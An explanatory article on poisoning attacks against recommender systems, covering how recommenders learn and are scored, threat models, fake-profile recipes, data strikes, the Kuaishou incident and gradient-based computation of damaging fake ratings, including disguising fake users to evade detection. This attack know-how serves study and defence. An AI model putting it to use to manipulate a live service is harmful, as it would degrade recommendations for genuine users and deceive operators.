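# Adversarial attacks that degrade recommender systems, and how vulnerability to them is estimated

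## How recommenders learn from users and how their quality is scored

A recommender system predicts which items a person will like, such as films, songs, news stories or products, and shows that person the most promising ones. Online shops, video and music services and social networks use such systems. Most of them learn from records of what people have rated, clicked, watched or bought. Almost anyone can add to those records by opening an account, so an adversary can feed a recommender false data. Some adversaries want to promote their own product or suppress a rival's, while others want to make recommendations worse for everybody. To understand this broader kind of attack and estimate the harm it could do to a given system, readers need some knowledge of how a recommender turns records into predictions and how researchers score those predictions.

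### Predicting from similar users

The basic record is the user-item matrix, a table with one row for each user and one column for each item. With explicit feedback, a cell holds an opinion the user stated, such as a rating of one to five stars. With implicit feedback, it records behaviour, such as a purchase or a click. Implicit feedback is far easier to collect, but it holds little evidence of what people dislike, as Hu, Koren and Volinsky point out in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*. A click suggests interest, but a missing click may mean either that the user dislikes the item or that they never came across it.

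Most of the table is empty. MovieLens-1M, a widely used collection of film ratings, holds about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users, but 95.5% of its cells are blank, according to *Towards Robust Recommendation*, a survey by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024). Many datasets are much sparser.

Collaborative filtering predicts a user's unknown preferences from the behaviour of other users, without needing descriptions of the items. Its oldest form uses nearest neighbours. To predict what Alice will think of an item, the system finds the users whose past ratings most resemble hers and looks at what they thought of it. The table below reproduces a small example from the teaching slides *Attacks on collaborative recommender systems*. Similarity here is the Pearson correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is high when two people's ratings rise and fall together.

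| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Similarity to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | ? | |
| User 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | −0.54 |
| User 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.68 |
| User 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | −0.72 |
| User 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | −0.02 |
| Fake user | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.87 |

Suppose the system predicts Alice's rating from only the most similar user. Without the fake user in the last row, that is User 2, who gave Item 5 two stars, so the system predicts two stars for Alice and does not recommend the item. When the fake user is added, its ratings are closer to Alice's than User 2's are. The prediction rises to five stars and Item 5 moves to the top of her recommendations, even though no genuine rating has changed. If Alice would actually have given the item two stars, the attack increases the prediction error from zero to three stars.

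Using only one neighbour exaggerates the danger. Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues used 20 in their experiments for *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, and with that many, a single fake profile usually cannot decide the result. But attackers can easily create more accounts. According to the slides, an attack that adds 3% more users raises the rating of the one item it promotes by about 1.5 stars on a five-star scale.

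The same slides report a shift of only about 0.15 stars when the recommender compares items instead of users. An item-based recommender predicts that Alice will like an item if it resembles items already in her history. For implicit data, a common measure of resemblance is the number of users who chose both items, divided by the square root of the product of the two items' user counts. A fake profile adds just one user to each of those counts. However, the slides also report a successful attack built specifically for item-based methods.

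A collaborative recommender relies entirely on data from its users, so it has to accept data from strangers, including fake users. Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, concludes that this openness makes it difficult to design a system that nobody can attack with fake profiles. Cheng and colleagues point out that the method itself provides no way to tell an invented profile from a real one. A new profile with unusual ratings may be fake, or it may belong to a real user with unusual tastes. Operators can add puzzles at registration and screen for suspicious profiles, which makes an attack harder to carry out, but the system still depends on what its users enter.

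### Embeddings and matrix factorization

Most later recommenders give each user and each item an embedding, a short list of numbers, rather than comparing rows of the table directly. They compute a score for a user and an item from their two embeddings. In matrix factorization, this score is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries.

$$\hat{y}_{ui} = e_u \cdot e_i$$

Here $e_u$ is the embedding of user $u$ and $e_i$ that of item $i$. Take embeddings of just two numbers, where the first happens to stand for seriousness and the second for action. A user at (0.9, −0.5) and a film at (1.0, −0.8) give a score of 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, while a film at (−0.6, 0.7) gives about −0.9, so the first film ranks higher. Nobody enters these numbers by hand, and often they have no clear meaning. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, speak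 of some 20 to 100 numbers per embedding, all inferred from the ratings. The training procedure looks for the embeddings that minimise

$$\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{known}} (r_{ui} - e_u \cdot e_i)^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert e_u\rVert^2 + \lVert e_i\rVert^2\right)$$

where $r_{ui}$ is the rating that the user actually gave. The term with $\lambda$ keeps the numbers small, so that the model does not merely memorise the few ratings it has.

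In the nearest-neighbour example, the fake user had to resemble Alice to do harm, but in matrix factorization everyone who rates an item affects its embedding, which is used in the prediction for every other user. Many versions also include simple averages. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the overall mean rating is 3.7 stars, a film tends to get 0.5 more than that, and a critical viewer rates 0.3 below it, so the first estimate is 3.9. False low ratings reduce the film's average, which lowers the estimate for every user.

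Squared error suits star ratings. It suits clicks less well, because a model that fits the table exactly would have to predict zero for everything the user has not yet clicked, and those are the very items it is supposed to rank. Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), which Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, introduced, avoids the difficulty by training on pairs. For each user $u$ it takes an item $i$ that the user chose and an item $j$ that the user did not, and assumes that $u$ prefers $i$. The model should then score $i$ above $j$. As a quantity to minimise, the BPR loss is

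$$L_{\text{BPR}} = -\sum_{(u,i,j)} \ln \sigma(\hat{y}_{ui} - \hat{y}_{uj}) + \lambda \lVert\Theta\rVert^2, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\Theta$ stands for all the embeddings together. If the chosen item leads by 2 points, the pair adds only about 0.13 to the loss. A tie adds 0.69, and if the chosen item trails by 2 points the pair adds about 2.13. Only the order and the gap matter, not the scores themselves.

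Training draws one such triple at a time at random and adjusts three embeddings. The chosen item's embedding moves towards the user's, the other item's moves away from it, and the user's moves in the direction that separates the two items. The adjustments are large when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order and small when it ranks them correctly. A fake user's clicks produce triples in the same way as a genuine user's, so each fake click moves item embeddings that genuine users share. These include the embeddings of items the fake user never clicked, which serve as the $j$ in the pair.

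The choice of loss considerably affects accuracy. Rendle and colleagues compared matrix factorization models on a sample of Netflix data with 10,000 users and 5,000 films. They found that a model with 8 numbers per embedding, trained with BPR, ranked films about as well as one with 128 numbers trained on a weighted squared error.

### Passing embeddings along a graph

The user-item matrix can also be drawn as a network, or graph, with a node for every user and every item and a link wherever a user has interacted with an item. A graph neural network builds each node's embedding partly out of the embeddings of the nodes linked to it. He, Li and colleagues (2020), in *LightGCN*, reduced the idea to its simplest form. Each user and item starts with an embedding of its own, marked layer 0, and these are the only numbers the model learns. A user's embedding at the next layer is a weighted sum over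 the items in that user's history:

$$e_u^{(k+1)} = \sum_{i \in N_u} \frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_u|}\sqrt{|N_i|}}\, e_i^{(k)}$$

Here $N_u$ is the set of items linked to user $u$, and $N_i$ is the set of users linked to item $i$. Items get new embeddings from their users by the same rule. After a few rounds, usually three, the model averages the embeddings across layers and takes dot products as before. It can be trained with the BPR loss. On three datasets, it beat an earlier, more complicated graph model by about 16% on average.

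After one round, a user's embedding contains the items in that user's history. After two, it contains the other users who chose those items, and a fake user may be among them. He and colleagues work out how strongly one user $v$ shapes another user $u$ in two rounds:

$$c_{v \to u} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_u|}\sqrt{|N_v|}} \sum_{i \in N_u \cap N_v} \frac{1}{|N_i|}$$

The influence grows with the number of items the two users share, and shrinks as those items become more popular and as $v$ becomes more active. Suppose a genuine user has 16 items, a fake user has 4, and they share one. If nobody else has chosen that item, the coefficient is 1/16. If 1,000 people have, it is 1/8,000. The fake link also raises $|N_i|$, which lowers the weight of everyone else on that item. So the mixing that makes graph models accurate also carries false data to users two steps away, though a single account has very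 little effect through a very popular item.

### Scoring predictions and lists

To measure quality, researchers hide part of the data, train the model on the rest, and compare its predictions with the hidden part. For star ratings the usual score is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), where $T$ is the set of hidden ratings and lower is better:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(u,i)\in T}(\hat{r}_{ui} - r_{ui})^2}$$

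Small differences in RMSE matter a good deal. Koren and colleagues recount that the Netflix Prize, a public contest that began in 2006, offered a million dollars for cutting the company's RMSE by 10%, from 0.9514 to 0.8563, a reduction of less than a tenth of a star. An attack that raised the error by the same amount would cancel an improvement that thousands of teams spent years pursuing.

Most services, however, show users a list of items without the predicted star ratings. The top-k list holds the $k$ items that the model ranks highest for a user, and an item on it is relevant if it is among that user's hidden interactions. The following definitions, from *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems* (Tamm, Damdinov and Vasilev, 2021), are for a single user; the published figure is normally the mean over users.

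- Precision@k is the number of relevant items on the list divided by $k$.
- Recall@k is the number of relevant items on the list divided by the number of relevant items the user has in all.
- Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant item, or 0 if the list contains none. Its mean over users goes by the name MRR.
- NDCG@k, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain, gives credit for each relevant item according to its position, and divides the total by the best total possible.

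In the common version of NDCG, where an item is either relevant or not, a relevant item at rank $p$ scores $1/\log_2(p+1)$, which is 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2, 0.5 at rank 3 and 0.43 at rank 4.

If a model recommends five items and places a user's two relevant items at ranks 1 and 4, their total discounted gain is 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. The best possible ranking places them at ranks 1 and 2, for a total of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so NDCG@5 is 1.43 / 1.63, or about 0.88. If an attack then pushes one of the items down to rank 3 and the other off the list, the total drops to 0.5. The best possible total is still 1.63, so NDCG@5 falls to about 0.31.

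| Metric | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Precision@5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Recall@5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| NDCG@5 | 0.88 | 0.31 |

If the attack had only moved the two items to ranks 3 and 5, precision and recall would have stayed the same, but NDCG@5 would have dropped to 0.54. None of these metrics is affected when only the irrelevant items on the list change, so researchers detect such changes with separate measures of how similar two lists are.

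Real scores are much lower than those in the example. He et al. report an NDCG@20 of 0.155 for their model on Gowalla, a dataset of places people visited, and 0.032 on a set of Amazon book reviews. Scores are low partly because an item the user would have enjoyed but never came across counts as a miss. A loss is hard to interpret without the starting score, because a fall of 0.01 is about 6% of the Gowalla score but nearly a third of the Amazon one.

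Cheng and colleagues define precision and recall by adding up hits across all users before dividing, instead of averaging each user's score. Pooled recall gives more weight to users with many hidden interactions, so an attack that mostly hurts occasional users will look milder.

Metrics with the same name can be computed differently. Tamm and colleagues ran ten software libraries on the same predictions and test data. All ten agreed on precision and recall. For NDCG@20, most returned 0.093, but others gave 0.09 and 0.08, and one gave 0.463 because it did not divide by the best possible total. In 7 of the 15 papers they examined, a reader could not be sure which definition was used. The problem persists. *Eval4DiRec* (2026), a framework for comparing newer recommender models, keeps its metric code in one place so that all models are scored with the same definitions. A drop in NDCG after an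 attack is evidence of damage only if the same code computed the scores before and after.

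## What the attacker wants, knows and can change

What an experiment lets the attacker do determines whether a large drop in NDCG should worry the operator of a real service. Researchers list their assumptions about the attacker in a threat model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of the model's life when the attack happens.

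### Goals

An untargeted attack aims to lower the quality of recommendations overall, while a targeted attack aims to raise or lower the exposure of chosen items. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, combine the two in a hybrid attack, whose author tries to maximise

$$R = \mu_1 R_{\text{av}} + \mu_2 R_{\text{in}}$$

Here $R_{\text{av}}$ is the total change that the attack causes in predictions for items users have not rated, and $R_{\text{in}}$ is the weighted sum of the predicted ratings for the chosen items, with weights that the attacker sets. If both coefficients are positive, the attacker wants to promote a product and spoil the other recommendations. If $\mu_1$ is negative, every change to the other recommendations counts against the attack. Li and colleagues describe this attacker as wanting to leave a "light trace".

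Suppose one set of fake ratings raises $R_{\text{in}}$ by 10 and disturbs the other predictions by 8, while a second set raises it by 7 and disturbs them by 1. With $\mu_2 = 1$ and $\mu_1 = 0.5$, the first set scores 14 and the second 7.5. With $\mu_1 = -0.5$, the first scores 6 and the second 6.5, so the attacker chooses the second set, giving up some promotion for a smaller side effect.

The trade can be worthwhile because side effects attract attention. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) points out that a recommender that suddenly favours one item above everything else is easy to spot. *VENOMREC* (2026), an attack on recommenders that use language models to interpret item text and images, shows that side effects can be small. On a clothing dataset, it gave a single promoted item an exposure rate of 0.717 in top-20 lists. Overall recommendation quality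 stayed stable, even when the attack promoted five items at once, because the promoted items mostly displaced weak recommendations. An operator who monitored only average NDCG would probably have missed the attack.

An untargeted attacker can disguise the fake accounts but cannot hide the damage in this way, because the attack is meant to cause a visible loss of quality. Partly for this reason, *Spattack* (2025), a paper on targeted attacks, describes targeted attacks as typically more harmful in practice.

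### Stages

A poisoning attack takes place during training, and an evasion attack takes place after it. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the difference with an online marketplace. Tampering with a shopper's browsing history changes what that shopper sees in the current session, while planting false purchase records in the training data changes what many shoppers see for as long as the model relies on those records. Poisoning therefore suits an attacker who wants to harm a whole service, and most untargeted attacks on recommenders use it.

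How long the harm lasts is less clear. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) observe in *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* that most research measures damage right after the attacker inserts the false data. A live service keeps collecting genuine data and updating its model, which may weaken the attack's effect.

### Knowledge

A white-box attacker knows everything about the victim model, including its training data, and a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its parameters.

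Authors use these labels loosely, so two "black-box" results may rest on quite different assumptions. *IndirectAD* (2025) describes a black-box attack but assumes that the attacker has public or partial data from the same platform or a closely related one. *AlignPoison* (2026) also describes a black-box attack, but its attacker has no such data and does not even know how popular each item is overall.

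Li and colleagues assume a fully informed attacker, citing Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They argue that an insider could reveal the algorithm and its settings, and an operator who had counted on secrecy would then have underestimated the danger. A fully informed (white-box) attacker can also do anything that a less informed (black-box) one can, so with the same budget the best white-box attack must be at least as damaging as the best black-box attack. NIST gives testing against the worst case as the main reason to study white-box attacks.

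But real attackers may know much less. *Spattack* calls access to the complete interaction history often unrealistic, because the data may be private or spread over many devices. Real attackers may not use sophisticated methods either. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 that attackers had altered to deceive it, all by fairly simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring images, and none by mathematical optimisation. Attackers of recommenders may behave differently.

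A white-box test is the better guide for an operator who wants to know how much damage an attack could do, but it doesn't measure how likely an attack is. A black-box attacker can also narrow the gap with a white-box attacker by collecting the victim system's outputs, training a surrogate model on them and planning the attack against the surrogate.

### Capabilities and budgets

Attackers usually open fake accounts and enter ratings or clicks from them. Some instead alter the profiles of genuine users, for example by making a person's browser send visits the person never intended. False data is harder to detect when it is mixed into a real history, but Nguyen and colleagues note that this method usually depends on a security flaw in the website, which makes it hard to use on a large scale. Users can also edit their own profiles, for example as a protest.

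Some recommenders train on users' own devices and collect only model updates, so a malicious client can send a harmful update directly. If a recommender uses item descriptions, an attacker can change their wording instead. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) say in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* that recommenders built on language models are especially vulnerable to this.

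| What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | Permission to register and rate | Cost of accounts and detection of bots |
| Genuine users' profiles | A security flaw, or the users' cooperation | Hard to repeat for many users |
| Updates from user devices | Control of devices that take part in training | Checks on incoming updates |
| Item text | The ability to write or edit descriptions | Checks for suspicious wording |

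An attack budget limits how much the attacker can change. Li and colleagues limit the ratio of fake to genuine users, the number of items each fake user can rate, and the range of ratings. *AlignPoison* limits the share of poisoned records in the final training set.

An attack's share of users can differ widely from its share of ratings. In MovieLens-1M, where users gave about 166 ratings each on average, increasing the number of users by 1% takes about 60 accounts. These contribute 1,200 ratings, or about 0.1% of the data, if each rates 20 films, but nearly 3% if each rates 500.

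An attacker needs far more accounts to reach 1% of users on a large platform. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service, has more than 400 million daily users, according to Caixin's *Kuaishou Halts Livestreams After Moderation Failure Floods Platform With Explicit Content* (2025), so 1% would be more than 4 million accounts. The attackers who disrupted the service in December 2025 used about 17,000, according to Li's *AI-powered cyberattack on Kuaishou exposes need to bolster defenses* (2025). That is nearly three times the number of users in MovieLens-1M, but only about 0.004% of Kuaishou's daily users.

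Percentages also don't reflect how hard it is to create fake accounts and keep them active. *IndirectAD* lists registration costs, bot detection, fraud detection based on links between accounts, and the need to time activity plausibly. Its experiments test none of these and measure only the effect of false data already in the system. The same 1% budget may therefore be trivial in a small experiment and out of reach on a large platform.

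### Early hand-made attacks

The first attacks on recommenders were simple. In each fake profile, the attacker gave the highest rating to an item they wanted to promote, or the lowest to one they wanted to suppress. They then rated some other items so that the profile looked ordinary and resembled those of real users. These attacks differ mainly in how the attacker chooses the other ratings.

| Attack | Ratings for the other items | What the attacker must know |
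|---|---|---|
| Random | Values scattered around the overall mean | The overall mean rating |
| Average | Values near each item's own mean | The mean rating of every item used |
| Bandwagon | The highest rating for a few very popular items, random values for the rest | Which items are popular |

Suppose that the overall mean is 3.7 stars, and that one film averages 4.6 and another 2.1. In a random attack, the fake profile rates both films about 3.7. In an average attack, it rates them about 4.6 and 2.1, so it correlates better with the ratings of most genuine users. The attacker has to find out many item means to do this, although some sites publish them.

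To run a bandwagon attack, the attacker only needs to know which items are popular, for example from a bestseller list. A few items attract a large share of all ratings, so a fake profile that includes them overlaps with the profiles of many genuine users. The attack works well against a nearest-neighbour recommender but should work less well against a graph model such as LightGCN, where a very popular item passes on very little influence from any single account.

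All three recipes promote or suppress one item. Without that item, they become crude untargeted attacks. The average attack is then especially weak, because adding a rating equal to an item's mean doesn't change the mean. Random profiles do more harm, but attacks that compute their ratings against a particular model can be much more effective, according to *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020).

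Fixed recipes are also easy to recognise once defenders know them. According to Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, this led researchers to develop attacks that adapt to their victim. But Nguyen and colleagues report that attackers still use the old recipes.

### Why anyone would degrade a whole service

A seller who pays for false ratings to promote an item keeps the profit from the extra sales. The profit from degrading somebody else's recommender is much less certain. Wang, Yu and colleagues write that a platform's competitors often carry out untargeted attacks, but they name no case. A rival would gain only if users noticed the decline, blamed the platform and moved to the rival's service rather than to a third one. The rival would also have to pay for the accounts used in the attack and take on the legal risk.

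Saboteurs who only want to cause harm do not need to profit from an attack, and neither do protesters. Protest is the motive that researchers have examined most closely. Vincent, Li and colleagues describe how the public could put pressure on technology companies by withholding data, giving it to a competitor or poisoning it. For example, a person who dislikes pop music could leave a pop playlist running in an empty room. They cite a survey in which 30% of respondents had already stopped or changed their use of some technology in protest against a company.

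Poisoning has the highest barriers of the three options. It takes time and sometimes technical skill, it is deceptive, and it may break computer abuse laws. It also worsens the service for other users, who may sympathise with the protest.

Not all protesters want to make recommendations worse. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) analyses groups of users who deliberately interact with content that a platform has suppressed. Under common assumptions about what the recommender is designed to maximise, the group's successful strategies also improve the recommender's performance. Such a group coordinates to change the training data, as an attacker would, but does no harm by the platform's own measure.

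### Data strikes

In a data strike, users withhold or delete their data but may go on using the service. A strike has the same aim as an untargeted attack and gives some idea of how many people it takes to degrade a recommender, though it is not strictly a poisoning attack because nobody enters false data.

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes with a matrix factorization model on MovieLens-1M and MovieLens-20M. They removed the ratings of randomly chosen strikers, retrained the model and tested it on hidden ratings. Strikers then received films ranked by average rating, since the retrained model had no data on them. The researchers counted how many films with hidden ratings of four stars or more appeared at the top of each user's ranking, and added up these hits over all users.

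With full data, the model found 77.4% of the hits on MovieLens-1M. Ranking films by average rating, without personalisation, found 1.4 percentage points fewer. A strike by 30% of users cut the model's figure to 76.7%, a drop of 0.7 points, which is about half the benefit of personalisation. When 37.5% of users took part, the model did no better than an item-based method from 1999.

| Effect of a strike by 30% of users | MovieLens-1M | MovieLens-20M |
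|---|---|---|
| Number of strikers | About 1,800 | About 41,400 |
| Benefit of personalisation lost, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit of personalisation lost, non-strikers | 25.4% | 4.2% |

The last row matters most for a comparison with fake users. Strikers give up their own personalised recommendations, and since they are 30% of users, this alone accounts for roughly 30 percentage points of the loss in each dataset. An attacker with fake accounts must do all the damage to real users. On the larger dataset, the strike hardly affected non-strikers. Participation had to reach 77% before they lost as much as non-strikers did on the smaller one. The paper attributes this to large datasets recording the same patterns of taste many times, so that the remaining users' data supplies most of the information the strikers removed.

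Carefully chosen false data could have a larger effect than missing data, so poisoning could do more than these figures show. Still, they give reason to doubt that a result on a small dataset will hold at the same percentage on a large platform. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*, written about the AI systems of 2026, similarly argues that as training sets grow, each person's share of influence shrinks and broad campaigns need more participants. Quartz put 30% of Netflix's subscribers at about 55 million people.

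Strikes by similar people had a more concentrated effect. When half of the women in MovieLens-1M went on strike, the other women lost about four times as large a share of their hits as non-striking men did. For users under 18, the ratio was about nine. Both groups' losses were small, at most 0.4% of hits, but a group with distinctive tastes can evidently harm its own members' recommendations far more than everyone else's.

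Vincent, Li and colleagues point out that poisoning by a company's own users can turn into a strike, in which users withhold their data. If the company detects the false data and deletes it, it still ends up with less data about those users. But if the company deletes fake accounts, it loses no data about real users and restores the recommender to its earlier state.

### Documented incidents

Manipulation of single items is common. Nguyen and colleagues describe companies that pay people a small fee per fraudulent rating to praise their own products or disparage a competitor's. They write that marketplaces such as Amazon and eBay are attacked this way daily, and also mention fake reviews written to get particular films recommended more often.

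Embarrassing recommendations can also arise without an attack. In 2002, Amazon's page for a spiritual guide by the televangelist Pat Robertson listed a sex manual among the items that the same customers had viewed. Neowin's *Amazon gets naughty!* attributes the link to Amazon's automatic tracking of what visitors viewed and bought. Pranksters could have created the link on purpose, but a few curious visitors could also have created it unintentionally.

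There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker poisoning a live recommender's training data to make its recommendations worse for everybody. Attempts may have gone unreported, since operators have little reason to announce them. They may also have gone unnoticed, since users' tastes change all the time and a gradual loss of accuracy could look like an ordinary shift in demand.

The closest well-documented event is the attack on Kuaishou. At about 10 p.m. on 22 December 2025, users found their feeds full of pornographic and violent livestreams (Ng, 2025, *'Has Kuaishou gone mad?'*). The flood lasted about 90 minutes. Kuaishou suspended livestreams to stop it and blamed organised "black and gray market" groups. The company's shares fell by as much as 6% the next day and closed down 3.5%, according to Yicai's *Kuaishou's Shares Slide After Hackers Flood Livestreams With Explicit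 Content*.

The incident shows that people will attack a whole service, and that a visible failure can cost its owner money. But according to news reports, Kuaishou failed to moderate a sudden mass of illegal content, and the reports give no sign that the attackers altered what the recommender had learned. Kuaishou could stop this content by switching off livestreams, whereas a poisoned recommender would keep using its distorted embeddings until the operator found and removed the false data and retrained the model.

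## Computing the most damaging fake ratings

The random, average and bandwagon attacks generate fake ratings the same way against every recommender. An attacker who knows how the recommender learns can instead calculate which fake ratings would do the most harm. This is difficult because the harm appears only after the recommender retrains, so the attacker has to work out how each fake rating would change the retrained model's predictions.

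### One optimization problem inside another

Researchers write poisoning as a two-level optimization problem:

$$\max_{\tilde{M}} \; R\big(\theta^*(\tilde{M})\big) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta^*(\tilde{M}) = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta;\, M, \tilde{M})$$

Here $M$ holds the genuine ratings and $\tilde{M}$ the fake ones. The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training, in which the operator finds the embeddings $\theta^*$ that minimise the training loss $L$ on all the ratings, without knowing that some are fake. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses $\tilde{M}$ to maximise the retrained model's damage score $R$.

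Trying every possible set of fake ratings to find the most damaging one is infeasible, because the recommender would have to be retrained for each set. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, point out that the number of possible sets of fake clicks is 2 raised to the product of the number of fake users and the number of items. In their smallest experiment, with 100 fake users and 300 items, that is $2^{30{,}000}$ sets.

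Li and colleagues showed in 2016 how to search for good fake ratings against matrix factorization, and much later work starts from their method. In symbols, their attack budget is $\alpha m$ fake users for $m$ genuine ones, at most $B$ rated items per fake user, and ratings between $-\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$. An untargeted attacker maximises only the $R_{\text{av}}$ part of their hybrid score, called the availability utility:

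$$R_{\text{av}} = \sum_{(i,j)\notin\Omega} \big(\hat{M}_{ij} - \bar{M}_{ij}\big)^2$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of user-item pairs with a genuine rating, $\bar{M}_{ij}$ is the model's prediction without the attack and $\hat{M}_{ij}$ is its prediction after the attack. Because of the square, changing one prediction by a full star counts as much as changing a hundred predictions by a tenth of a star.

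This utility measures how far predictions move from the clean model's predictions, rather than from users' true ratings, which the attacker cannot know for unrated items. If the clean model predicted four stars, the poisoned model predicts three, and the user would have given three, the utility rises even though the prediction improved. Large changes usually do harm, since the clean predictions were the model's best estimates, but they may not affect what users see. An attack that lowers all of one user's predictions by half a star increases $R_{\text{av}}$ but leaves that user's top-k list unchanged. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, cite this mismatch as the reason the 2016 attack is less effective against recommenders that show ranked lists.

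### Following the effect through retraining

To improve a set of fake ratings step by step, the attacker needs the gradient of $R$, which measures how much $R$ changes when each rating changes slightly. A one-dimensional example shows how to compute it without retraining the model for every change.

Suppose that every user's embedding is the single number 1 and stays there. The predicted rating of an item is then simply the item's own number, $v$. Ratings run from −2 to +2, with 0 as neutral. With the regularization weight $\lambda$ set to 1, training chooses the $v$ that minimises

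$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - v)^2 + v^2$$

At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives $\sum (r_i - v) = v$ and therefore

$$v = \frac{\sum r_i}{n+1}$$

An item with four genuine ratings of +1 has $v = 4/5 = 0.80$. One fake rating of −2 lowers the sum to 2 and raises the number of ratings to five, so $v$ falls to 2/6, or 0.33. The same fake rating lowers $v$ far less for an item with 100 genuine ratings of +1.

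| Genuine ratings of +1 | Prediction before | Prediction after one fake −2 | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.0009 |

For each user who has not rated the item, the fake rating adds about 250 times as much to $R_{\text{av}}$ when the item has four ratings as when it has 100. An attacker who maximises $R_{\text{av}}$ therefore gains most from items with few ratings. But the hidden interactions used to test a recommender seldom include such items, so an attack with a high $R_{\text{av}}$ may reduce NDCG only slightly.

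The formula for $v$ also supplies the gradient. Once the fake rating is in the data, the first item has five ratings, so raising the fake rating by a small amount raises $v$ by a sixth of that amount. For the second item the fraction is 1/102. Li and colleagues apply the same reasoning to full embeddings. They start from the optimality conditions, the equations that must hold when training has reached a minimum, and differentiate them. When a fake user with embedding $\tilde{u}$ changes a rating of item $j$, the item's embedding moves at the rate

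$$\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial \tilde{M}_{ij}} \approx \Big(\lambda I + \sum_{u \text{ rated } j} u\,u^{\top}\Big)^{-1} \tilde{u}$$

The sum runs over all users who rated the item, genuine or fake, and $I$ is the identity matrix. If every user embedding equals 1 and the item has five ratings, the expression reduces to 1/(1 + 5), the same one-sixth as before.

The full attack, called projected gradient ascent, repeats a short loop:

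1. Give each fake user a random set of items and random starting ratings.
2. Train the model on the genuine and fake ratings together.
3. Compute the gradient of $R$ with respect to every fake rating.
4. Move each fake rating a step in the direction that increases $R$.
5. Cut any rating that has left the permitted range back to the nearest limit. This is the projection.
6. Return to step 2 until the ratings stop changing.

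If the fake rating for the item with four genuine ratings starts at 0, the model trains to $v = 0.67$. This is below the clean value of 0.80, so lowering the rating widens the gap, and the loop lowers it to the limit of −2. If the fake rating starts at +1.5 instead, $v$ is 0.92, above the clean value, so raising the rating widens the gap. The loop ends at +2, where $v$ is 1.00 and the squared change is 0.04, less than a fifth of the 0.22 that a rating of −2 would have achieved. It stays at +2 because lowering the rating slightly would reduce the change.

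The loop can settle on fake ratings that do more damage than similar ones but are not the most damaging overall. It also never changes the items it drew at random in the first step. The damage it finds is therefore a lower limit on what the best attack with the same budget could do. An operator who runs it and sees little harm has not shown the system is safe, because only a mathematical proof can rule out a stronger attack.

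### The 2016 experiments and the cost of disguise

Li and colleagues tested the attack on MovieLens data with 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users. They kept only users with at least 20 ratings and shifted the rating scale to run from −2 to +2. They varied the percentage of fake profiles and compared profiles from projected gradient ascent, a disguised version of these, and profiles with random ratings of random films. Projected gradient ascent raised the RMSE most, the disguised version slightly less and random profiles least. The rise was slightly smaller when the attacker also wanted to keep one film's ratings low. Results were similar for nuclear norm minimization, another way of filling in the rating matrix, which they tested on only 1,000 users and 1,700 films because it takes more computation.

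The experiments show the increases in RMSE only as curves, with no numbers in the text. RMSE usually compares predictions with hidden ratings, but here it compares the predictions after the attack with the clean model's predictions, so it starts at zero. The experiments are good evidence that computed ratings change a model's predictions more than random ones do at the same budget, but they don't measure how much worse the recommendations became for users.

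The undisguised fake users were easy to recognise because they rated films picked at random, whereas real people mostly rate popular ones. A standard statistical test distinguished the two groups (p < 0.05). In the disguised version, the attacker's score includes a penalty for ratings that differ from what genuine users typically give each film. The attacker sets the weight of this penalty, and a higher weight makes the fake users more realistic but less damaging. At the weight Li and colleagues chose, the test no longer found a clear difference (p of about 0.7), and the attack was only slightly less effective.

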